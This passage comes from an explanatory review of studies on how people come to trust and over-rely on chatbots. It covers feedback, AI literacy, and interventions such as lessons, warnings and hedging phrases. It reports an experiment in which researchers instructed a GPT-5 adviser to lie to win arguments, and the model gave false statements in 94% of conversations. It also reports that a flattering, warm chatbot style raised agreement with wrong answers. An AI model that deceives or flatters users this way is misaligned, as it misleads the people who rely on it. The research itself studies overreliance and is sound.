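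Feedback protected people from the always-wrong adviser (21% with feedback against 48% without), but it left them more exposed to the first error of an adviser that had always been right (67% against 38%). People who had seen that adviser be right every time had good reason to trust it, as did those whose video assistant turned deceptive. The 10-point difference between the two advisers without feedback could easily be due to chance.

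Conversations persuaded more people than hints did (42% against 17% overall), but the adviser's record had a similar effect on both, at least on the researchers' main measure. People may have learned how often the adviser was right without developing any special trust through conversation.

### People trusted the AI more than other participants

In Experiment 4, 263 US adults discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the final disagreement, people ended up agreeing with the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which were not significantly different.

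These human advisers were not experts. The researchers assigned them a side at random, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. Even when defending a right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears such a claim may doubt the adviser even after feedback shows that the answer was right. The experiment doesn't show whether people would trust a chatbot over a teacher or a doctor.

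Participants sided with the AI in 83% of first disagreements, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and falls as people see errors, rather than growing as they see successes. That fits most of their results, although the 67% and 38% in Experiment 3 suggest that a confirmed good record can also add to trust.

### Why ordinary chatbots may differ

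The researchers told the model to win the argument, to lie if that helped, to build rapport and never to change sides. When it argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. An ordinary chatbot has not been told to defend its mistakes and may back down if the user objects. People would therefore probably accept an ordinary chatbot's errors less often than they accepted wrong answers in these conversations, but more often than they accepted wrong hints, which came with no reasons.

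The choice of questions matters just as much. Without feedback, people sided with the always-wrong adviser in 89% of final disagreements when they were least sure of their own answer, but in 48% when they were right and almost certain. People usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, so the higher figure may be closer to ordinary use. Even when people were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that people often get wrong, so confidence may be a better guide on other questions.

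Participants also earned nothing for right answers, and the experiment took place in one sitting. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to learn, but the errors are much rarer than they were in this study.

### How much should a few errors change someone's mind?

A person who has seen a chatbot fail four times in a row need not conclude that it is useless. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with a benchmark from probability theory, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers. If someone starts out believing that the chatbot's accuracy is *p*, and that belief has the weight of *S* earlier answers, then after *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones the new estimate should be

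(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Suppose two people both expect an adviser to be right 80% of the time, then see it give four wrong answers. If the first person's initial belief carries as much weight as ten observed answers, their estimate should fall to 8/14, or 57%. If the second person's carries only as much weight as two, it should fall to 1.6/6, or 27%. A student with years of good experience with chatbots could therefore reasonably still expect the always-wrong adviser to be right more often than not.

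An experiment gave 240 participants feedback on 30 answers from a simulated AI, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Participants also carried their estimates from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. When an estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it tended to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

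The updates behind that average were uneven. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that people left their stated belief unchanged after 67.3% of answers. When they did change it, the change was close to the benchmark. Some may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. But people who never moved it ended each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else.

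*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants made most of their adjustment in the first four to six rounds of feedback. After 15 rounds, though, they still rated an accurate AI above an equally accurate human.

Correcting people's beliefs about a chatbot may not change how much they rely on it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), extra information made some of people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy more realistic, but they followed its recommendations about as much as before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users said their trust was unchanged after experiencing hallucinations, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. One user had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Unchanged trust may be reasonable, since some of these users may have expected errors all along.

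### Growing confidence without feedback

Using a chatbot can also raise people's confidence in it when nobody tells them how well it did. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes experiments in which people planned events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In the first study, 200 people could ask for a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had secretly removed a key step. People who took the advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it.

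People who choose to ask for advice may differ from those who don't, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive it or not. This time the researchers had removed three steps from each plan. People with advice included 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for people without it. Even so, those who received the advice became more confident in the AI. Some of that confidence was justified, because their plans covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for the other group.

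In Colombatto and colleagues' study, average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice, so their conclusion that advice raises people's confidence in themselves is too broad. Receiving advice left people who had started out unsure slightly more confident and those who had started out sure slightly less so. Neither effect lasted, since people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves or in the AI before a later event.

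Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for longer, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone, to test whether they had learned to spot fakes themselves. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had good reason to trust it.

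The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But on new items that people judged alone afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes this as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. No group did the same task without AI, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the 15.3-point drop.

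The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants (27%) as "Progressive Learners", who began as sceptics and later said that the chatbot had taught them to spot fakes. They classed another 14 (21%) as "Dependency Developers", who increasingly let it do the checking. The measured decline is an average over all participants, so it doesn't show that the 18 who felt they had improved got worse. The classification is also uncertain, because the paper uses the same quotations from one participant as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

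### Which everyday tasks provide feedback?

Outcome feedback is most useful when it arrives quickly and applies to a specific answer. Running code often provides this, because a crash shows within seconds that something is wrong, although a program that runs may still give wrong results. Exercises with an answer key also provide it, if students use the key. Telling the chatbot that it was wrong may change its next answer without teaching the user anything.

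On other tasks, feedback is late, unclear or missing. A student may wait weeks for an essay grade. Because the grade covers argument, style and facts together, it may not reveal that a date was wrong. Someone who follows bad health advice for a cold will probably recover anyway and may credit the advice, while the effects of a bad diet can take years to appear. Someone who believes a false claim about history may never face a consequence that exposes the error.

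When errors are rare, users learn slowly that a chatbot is unreliable, even if they get prompt feedback. At the 13.9% error rate that testers found for voting questions, a user who checked five answers would have a 47% chance of finding no errors (0.861⁵), and a user who checked 20 would have about a 5% chance. What people learn from one task may also mislead them in another. A student whose chatbot has written working code all term has good evidence that it can write code, but may bring some of that trust to a history essay, where its mistakes are much harder to notice.

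## Do people who understand a chatbot's limits rely on it better?

People can learn how a chatbot works and where it fails before they see it make mistakes. Researchers call this knowledge AI literacy. The evidence on whether it makes people more careful looks contradictory. In one set of studies, people who knew less about AI were more eager to use it. In another, people who said they understood the technology better were worse at judging how well they had done with ChatGPT's help.

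### Less knowledge, more interest in using AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, first surveyed four groups totaling 432 people. In each group, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

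The researchers then ran seven studies, which mostly found the opposite. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and related technology and read a sample report by ChatGPT. They then rated how they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings tended to be half a point lower for every ten more questions a student answered correctly.

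The table shows the correlation between test scores and interest in AI in five of the studies, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Measure of interest | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | How they would use AI for assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
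| 1,000 online participants | General attitude to AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Another study compared 27 countries and found that people in countries with less AI expertise were more positive about AI products. The survey was done in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and a difference between countries may not hold between individuals.

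Careless answers could account for some of the link. The online workers averaged about 1.8 on a five-point scale of past AI use. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 and do badly on the test, and so would look like a heavy user who knew little. Tully and colleagues screened participants with attention checks, but simple checks don't catch everyone.

### Does AI seem like magic?

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to need human qualities. Someone who knows that a program matches patterns to predict how funny a joke is won't credit it with a sense of humour, but someone who doesn't know this may be amazed. The researchers argue that this awe makes people want to use AI.

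In the sample of 1,006 US adults, people with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But the researchers' estimate suggests that seeing AI as magical accounted for only about 10–30% of the link between knowledge and interest. In the sample of 1,000, seeing AI as magical and feeling awe could together account for the whole link, but the link was very small in that sample.

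Better evidence comes from an experiment in which another 1,006 people rated whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do ten jobs. Some saw jobs that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Others saw jobs such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources. People with lower test scores were more willing to give AI the first kind of job and less willing to give it the second. So people who know less about AI don't always want to use it more, and they may want to use it less for checking facts.

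A supplementary experiment did not clearly support the magic explanation. The researchers asked 1,032 people to think of AI-written music as either magical or efficient, and the link between knowledge and interest did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Interest in AI was also different from confidence in its abilities. In the sample of 1,000, people with lower test scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more. In a survey of 203 people, test scores were not significantly related to how capable people thought AI was. Neither result suggests that people who knew less overestimated AI's accuracy.

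### People who claimed more knowledge overestimated their scores

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) looked at people who were already using a chatbot. In Study 1, 246 US adults solved 20 reasoning problems from the LSAT, the law school admission test. They had to send ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, at least one message about each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they got right. The comparison group was 3,543 people from an earlier study, who averaged 9.45 correct answers on the same problems without AI.

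Study 2, with 452 people, added a new group without AI and promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

| Group | Right answers out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT users scored more than three points higher than people without it, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. In Study 2, people without AI overestimated by just as much, which suggests that ChatGPT did not cause the overestimation. The two groups were also about equally good at telling which of their answers were right, with discrimination of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

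Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire of 31 statements on which people rated themselves. It covers technical understanding, critical appraisal (judging AI and its output) and practical application. Only technical understanding was significantly correlated with greater overestimation in both studies, at 0.21 and 0.20. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical application. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people.

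People who rated their technical understanding highly did not score noticeably worse on the problems, but they gave higher estimates of their scores. We would expect this if some people rate themselves generously on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test scores. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have rated their AI skills higher. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overrate their expertise.

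Overestimating a score is also different from overreliance. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 out of 20 on these problems, well above the average person without AI, so following it was usually a good idea. Participants did overtrust it, though, estimating that it would have solved about 18 problems alone. The researchers don't report how often people followed its wrong answers, or whether those who claimed more knowledge did so more often.

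Participants also described how they had used ChatGPT. The researchers classed 145 of the 246 as highly trusting, which usually meant pasting in the question and taking the answer, and 53 as using it only to verify answers they had worked out themselves. The published average score is 10.5 for those 53 and 13.0 for the trusting group. The 10.5 may be a mistake, because the averages for the four groups combine to 12.5, not the 12.98 reported for everyone. If it is correct, it would suggest that checking did harm.

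### Students who say they check

In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) asked 382 undergraduates at a US university directly about checking chatbot answers. The students rated 20 statements about how they used language models for academic writing. Hossain grouped the statements into four types of reliance and assigned each student to the type whose statements they rated highest on average.

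| Type | How the student uses AI | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Deliberately, checking what it produces | 131 |
| Instrumental | For limited jobs such as rephrasing sentences | 118 |
| Dialogic | As a partner for developing text over several rounds | 116 |
| Dependent | To do the writing, with little revision | 17 |

The students also rated their own AI literacy on a seven-point scale. Among students with the same amount of experience with AI, those who scored one point higher had 89% lower odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic.

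The odds ratio of 0.11 makes the link look stronger than it is. The literacy score appears to be the average of a core literacy score and a score for experience with AI, so if experience stays the same, core literacy has to rise by two points to raise the average by one. Each extra point of core literacy therefore went with odds of being Dependent about a third (√0.11) as high. Among students with the same core literacy, each extra point of experience went with odds about 2.3 times as high. All of these figures are imprecise because only 17 students were Dependent.

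The two questionnaires also overlap. One statement about Strategic reliance is "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources", and one about literacy is "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content". A student who thinks of themselves as careful will probably agree with both. The survey may therefore show only that students describe themselves consistently.

It is also unclear who the Strategic students were. In written answers, 47 of 361 students said they refused to use AI on principle. Hossain says these students scored near the bottom for every type of reliance, which contradicts Hossain's statement that every participant averaged at least 5 out of 7 on one type. If some of these students ended up in the Strategic group, it includes both people who avoid chatbots and people who check their answers.

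Strategic students had the lowest scores for writing outcomes, averaging 2.37 out of 7 for quality, while Dependent students averaged 5.24. The Strategic students did not necessarily write worse, because the statements were about what students used AI to achieve, and anyone who used it less would score lower. Hossain makes the same point and warns that such questionnaires give higher scores for dependence. Nobody marked the students' essays or counted the errors they had copied from a chatbot.

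### Three kinds of understanding

Someone may know how a language model is trained, feel skilled at using one, or habitually check its answers, and any of these can be true without the others. A computer science student may know that models predict text and still paste in an answer without checking it, while a history student who knows nothing about training data may look up every date a chatbot gives.

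Most AI literacy questionnaires measure how skilled people think they are. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 scales in an earlier review used self-ratings and three tested performance. According to *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), self-rated and tested AI literacy often correlate weakly or not at all. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), the correlation was negative (−0.39), but the p-value of about 0.21 implies a sample of only around 12 students, so the result could easily be due to chance.

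Even people's ratings of their own AI literacy vary with the kind of skill. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated their practical use and critical appraisal of AI about 1.2 points above the middle of a seven-point scale, but they rated their technical understanding 1.7 points below it. A single literacy score would not show this difference.

Tests are better evidence of knowledge, but they may not cover a chatbot's limits. Tully and colleagues used two tests, with 42 questions in total, on topics such as the first step in machine learning, where cloud services store data, and which organisations may see a patient's health records. None covers whether a chatbot can invent a fact or how to check its answer, so someone could get every question right without knowing that a fluent answer may be false.

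Researchers have to watch people work with AI to measure how they check its work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) distinguishes measures of performance with AI from self-ratings and knowledge tests. It cites a review that found no validated test of the full set of skills for controlling AI agents, which includes checking their work.

People who habitually check chatbot answers can still miss errors. *Why we believe chatbots* notes that digital literacy, subject expertise and time pressure affect both whether people check an answer and whether the check succeeds. A user who suspects that a chatbot has invented a legal case can search for the case's name. But if the case is real and the chatbot has misdescribed the ruling, the user has to read and understand the judgment.

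### What the studies tested

The studies by Tully, Fernandes and Hossain measured different kinds of understanding and different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table shows which combinations they tested.

| Outcome | Tested knowledge | Self-rated literacy | Habit of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to use AI | Tully and colleagues: people who knew less were usually more interested | Not tested | Not tested |
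| Trusting AI | Tully and colleagues: people who knew less did not rate AI as more capable | Not tested | Not tested |
| Judging one's own score | Not tested | Fernandes and colleagues: people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated more | Fernandes and colleagues: no clear difference, based on people's own descriptions |
| Rejecting a wrong answer | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

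Hossain's survey doesn't fit any of these rows because it linked self-rated literacy to how students said they used AI. The rating of AI's capability is only a rough measure of trust.

The last row matters most for overreliance, and it is empty. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people followed wrong answers and linked this to trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence, none of which is knowledge of AI. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback, but that was knowledge of the subject, not of AI. Marcoccia and colleagues list as an open question whether teaching people how language models fail would protect them from wrong advice.

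The other outcomes can't fill this gap. Suppose one person asks a chatbot 100 questions a year and another asks it 300, and the chatbot answers a tenth of them incorrectly. If the first person adopts 8 of their 10 wrong answers and the second adopts 18 of their 30, the first has a higher overreliance rate (80% against 60%) but adopts fewer wrong answers. Tully and colleagues' results can't rule out that someone who knows a lot about AI might be like the first person, using the chatbot less but checking its answers no better.

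Researchers also disagree about whether people who know more about AI use it less. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* predicts that students with higher AI literacy will be more likely to keep using ChatGPT, and cites earlier education research that supports this. One possible reason for the disagreement is that regular users tend to feel skilled, so they would rate their own AI literacy higher than less frequent users do, even if they scored no higher on a knowledge test.

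### Why a correlation can't settle it

Even if people with higher AI literacy did reject more wrong answers, the reason might be that they have more education or are more careful in general. Among Tully and colleagues' 401 online workers, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a general knowledge quiz. The link between AI knowledge and AI use remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge and several other traits, but traits they didn't measure could still explain it.

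Experience could also lead people both to learn a chatbot's limits and to check its answers. All 14 students whom Hossain interviewed had seen a chatbot make up citations, and most of those who checked its output had taught themselves to do so. Some described moving from dependence to more careful use over several semesters. A student who has been misled by an invented source may start checking references and also read about why chatbots invent them. The reading would then be associated with better checking without having caused it.

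Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI instead of trying to change it, because teaching people about AI takes time and motivation. To find out whether understanding reduces overreliance, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group how chatbots fail, then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong answers. They would need to record which answers people followed, since a trust questionnaire would not be enough. If understanding reduces overreliance, the taught group should follow fewer wrong answers than the other group and about as many right ones.

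## Can lessons, warnings and design reduce overreliance?

A small experiment in Estonia used a similar design. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 school pupils aged 18 and 19 to read either a lesson about ChatGPT or only a general introduction to it. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT beside it. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

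### A four-minute lesson

The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading the lesson. The puzzles came from a competition for pupils four or five years younger, and the suggestions were real answers from GPT-4o. For the wrong suggestions, the researchers chose answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. One gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still followed it.

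| | Lesson (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right suggestions followed | 63.2% | 80.9% |

Across both groups, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The lesson did not significantly change that rate, but it made pupils significantly less likely to follow correct suggestions (p = 0.025). The gap between the two rates narrowed from 25 points to 14, so if anything, pupils who had read the lesson were worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

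The title's "does not reduce" is too strong for a study with so few pupils. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on reliance on wrong suggestions from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. This is evidence against the lesson halving overreliance, but the data are consistent with it cutting overreliance by a third or making it slightly worse. If the true effect were the observed 7-point drop, researchers would need about 260 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect on right suggestions is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points.

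Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who read the lesson in under 30 seconds. This probably made the lesson look more effective, since pupils who rush through a text may also rush through puzzles.

The answer format may have exaggerated the lesson's drawback. Pupils first had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's suggestion. Those who said no then chose from four answers that did not include ChatGPT's. A pupil who wanted to work out the puzzle before deciding, as a good lesson might advise, could therefore say no to a correct suggestion and then find the correct answer missing.

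Rejecting a wrong suggestion seldom helped pupils either. They then found the right answer 22 times out of 69 (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) warns that a test score can hide a lesson's benefit, because someone may correctly decide not to use a model's answer but be unable to solve the problem alone. The paper examines an earlier attempt to teach people the kinds of question a model gets wrong, which had not raised their accuracy. It recommends testing directly whether people can predict when the model will fail.

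Pupils who had read the lesson said they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly more about its limits. They may have known the limits already. They also took no longer to decide whether to use a suggestion. Across all pupils, those who took longer followed fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so they seem to have doubted the suggestions in general.

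A longer course may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on language models were 15.5 percentage points less likely than other students to accept suggested prompts in a science task. The difference was mainly in vague prompts, and when workshop students did accept one, they asked follow-up questions more often (59.2% against 27.9%). The paper also concludes that they judged the model's answers more accurately, but the result it cites shows only that their judgements differed more between clear and vague prompts, not that they were more accurate overall.

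### Playing the part of a model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more active lesson with 274 US adults. About half of them spent around 15 minutes playing a language model in training:

1. They predicted the next word in a text.
2. They answered questions by imitating sample answers.
3. They chose between two acceptable answers, trying to pick the one that a model of human preferences would score higher.

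Their error or reward score changed after each choice. The other participants watched a video on the history of AI.

Everyone then chatted with an AI that tried to influence them. It asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended hotels while giving some priority. Participants knew they would not pay real money. Those who had played the model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

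A 42% drop in odds is a smaller drop in probability. The AI that asked for money without a cause persuaded 32.4% of the people who had watched the video. If the average effect applied there, the AI would have persuaded about 22% of those who had played the model.

People can be persuaded without adopting a wrong answer, as when they give to a children's charity. Persuasion became less successful in all three situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may build a general resistance that also blocks good advice. There was some sign of finer judgement among people who agreed to pay. Those who had played the model gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the groups being compared may contain different kinds of people.

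It is also unclear which part of the lesson mattered. The lesson raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who was persuaded. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The lesson also covered persuasion, and in one exercise participants produced persuasive messages about losing weight. Recognising persuasive techniques may have helped them more than knowing how developers train a model.

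### Explaining the risks

A warning takes less of the user's time than a lesson. Zhou and colleagues compared the usual warning that AI can make mistakes with structured risk information, presented on a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets covered general risks and others risks specific to health. Half of the sets also explained the features of language models that lead to these problems.

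The resulting drop in trust was a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), and health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how language models work made no significant difference, although the result was close to significant (p = 0.071).

Before the warnings, Zhou and colleagues gave participants a two-question test of AI knowledge. In the group without cards, people with lower scores trusted chatbots more and were more confident that they could decide when to use them. This differs from Tully and colleagues' surveys, in which people who knew less did not rate AI as more capable. The trust scale in Zhou and colleagues' newer experiment also measured whether people would act on a chatbot's advice and share personal details with it, which may explain some of the difference.

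The cards brought the less informed group's trust closer to that of the better informed. Only people who already knew more about AI became surer about when to rely on a chatbot, and people low in need for cognition became less sure. These results come from a series of exploratory tests, some of which could look significant by chance. The evidence linking knowledge to changes in confidence is fairly strong (p = 0.001), but the evidence linking it to changes in trust is weaker (p = 0.033).

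Participants' comments suggest why lower trust did not make them more confident. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. The examples did help some participants notice problems. One wrote, "Some of the responses I thought were fine before it was pointed out".

Zhou and colleagues did not measure reliance, and some participants may have given lower trust ratings simply because they had just read a list of faults. In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a warning exercise made people trust AI less as a source of information, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before.

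### Colour-coding doubtful figures

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested a warning attached to particular figures rather than a general warning that applies equally to every answer. They ran their two experiments in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, so the models' error rates are out of date, but people's responses to the warnings are still informative.

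In the first experiment, 90 people compared pairs of cars to find which had more cargo space relative to its length. Those with AI-based search took about half as long as those with an ordinary search engine and did equally well on four easy pairs. The fifth pair included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. On that pair, 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine users. Twenty-three AI users asked one question, received a wrong answer and followed it.

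In the second experiment, all 120 participants used AI-based search on two easy pairs and one misleading pair. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a third group saw no colours.

| Display | Chose correctly on the misleading pair |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
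| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed high in all three groups. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. On the misleading pair, 31 people who saw colours began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, and 15 of them asked a useful follow-up question. Of the 19 people who began the same way without colours, two did. The colours did not clearly change people's trust in the tool, which all three groups rated about equally reliable.

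The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the misleading pair, so a user who doubted a red figure could get the right one just by asking again. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, as GPT-5.1 did on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions. The experiment shows that a well-placed warning can get people to check, but their scores would probably improve less with an ordinary chatbot.

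### "I'm not sure, but…"

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added a phrase of doubt to a random half of the answers. Everyone could also search the internet.

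| What participants saw | Gave Copilot's answer when it was right | Gave Copilot's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 90.2% | 52.2% |

People in the first row never saw Copilot's answers, so their results show how often people reach the same answers on their own. In an exploratory analysis, "I'm not sure" lowered the rate of following wrong answers by about 15 points without lowering it for right ones. In the main test, it raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, while the smaller gain from "It's not clear" was not significant.

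People without AI still did best, at 74.2%. They used an internet search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. However, Copilot was wrong half the time in this experiment, and the AI users could have done better than the others with a more accurate chatbot.

Expressions of uncertainty also made people less likely to follow right answers, which the averages don't show. People followed right answers 83.1% of the time when "It's not clear" came first, compared with 94.8% without the phrase. For wrong answers, the phrase lowered the rate from 67.2% to 52.0%. "I'm not sure" had smaller effects, lowering the rate from 92.9% to 89.2% for right answers and from 56.4% to 48.0% for wrong ones.

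These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a chatbot added the phrase to every answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. If *a* is the chatbot's accuracy, "It's not clear" would change the user's score by

15.2 × (1 − *a*) − 11.7 × *a* percentage points.

The result is positive only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time, or about 69% for "I'm not sure." Good chatbots are right more often than that on most everyday questions, so putting the phrase on every answer would probably lower their users' scores. The phrase is more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers.

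### Web search beside the chatbot

Even a well-placed warning does little to help someone who can't check the answer. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a GPT-4.1 chatbot and a web search button available on the same page. The chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

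Most people either checked habitually or not at all. Eighty-two visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, and 63 never did. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject right answers.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants rated their trust after the questions, so some may have lowered their rating because they had found errors.

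Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy, possibly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer marked correct was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which some sources rank ahead of Colombia. A user who checked could easily find a page with the same mistake.

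Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, and they suggest using such tools for verification. But someone who used other AI tools more than usual on a particular question was no more accurate on it, so the people who use several tools may simply be better at finding answers.

The experiment also gives some evidence on AI literacy, which the studies in the previous section did not test against wrong answers. Participants rated their familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token". When the chatbot was wrong, those who reported more familiarity were more likely to find the right answer, but they were not significantly less likely to adopt the chatbot's answer. They may mainly have been better at finding the right answer once they had rejected the chatbot's.

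Half of the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the effect on right answers was not significant. But that effect was nearly as large (odds about 1.9 times as high, p = 0.057), so warmth probably made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong.

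Overreliance still occurred in this experiment, even with a web search button on the page. Everyone had the button, so the experiment can't show how much it reduced overreliance.

### Did people also follow fewer right answers?

The table compares these measures by their effect on wrong and right answers. Each arrow runs from the comparison group to the group that received the measure.

| Measure | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
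|---|---|---|
| Short lesson (Puppart and Aru) | 55.9% → 48.7%, not significant | 80.9% → 63.2% |
| Role-playing lesson (Fan and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Risk cards (Zhou and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Red and green figures (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Wrong choices on the misleading pair: 74% → 42% | Little change in accuracy on easy pairs |
| "I'm not sure" on half of answers (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | 67.0% → 52.2% | 88.5% → 90.2% |
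| Web search button (Yazan and colleagues) | No comparison group | No comparison group |

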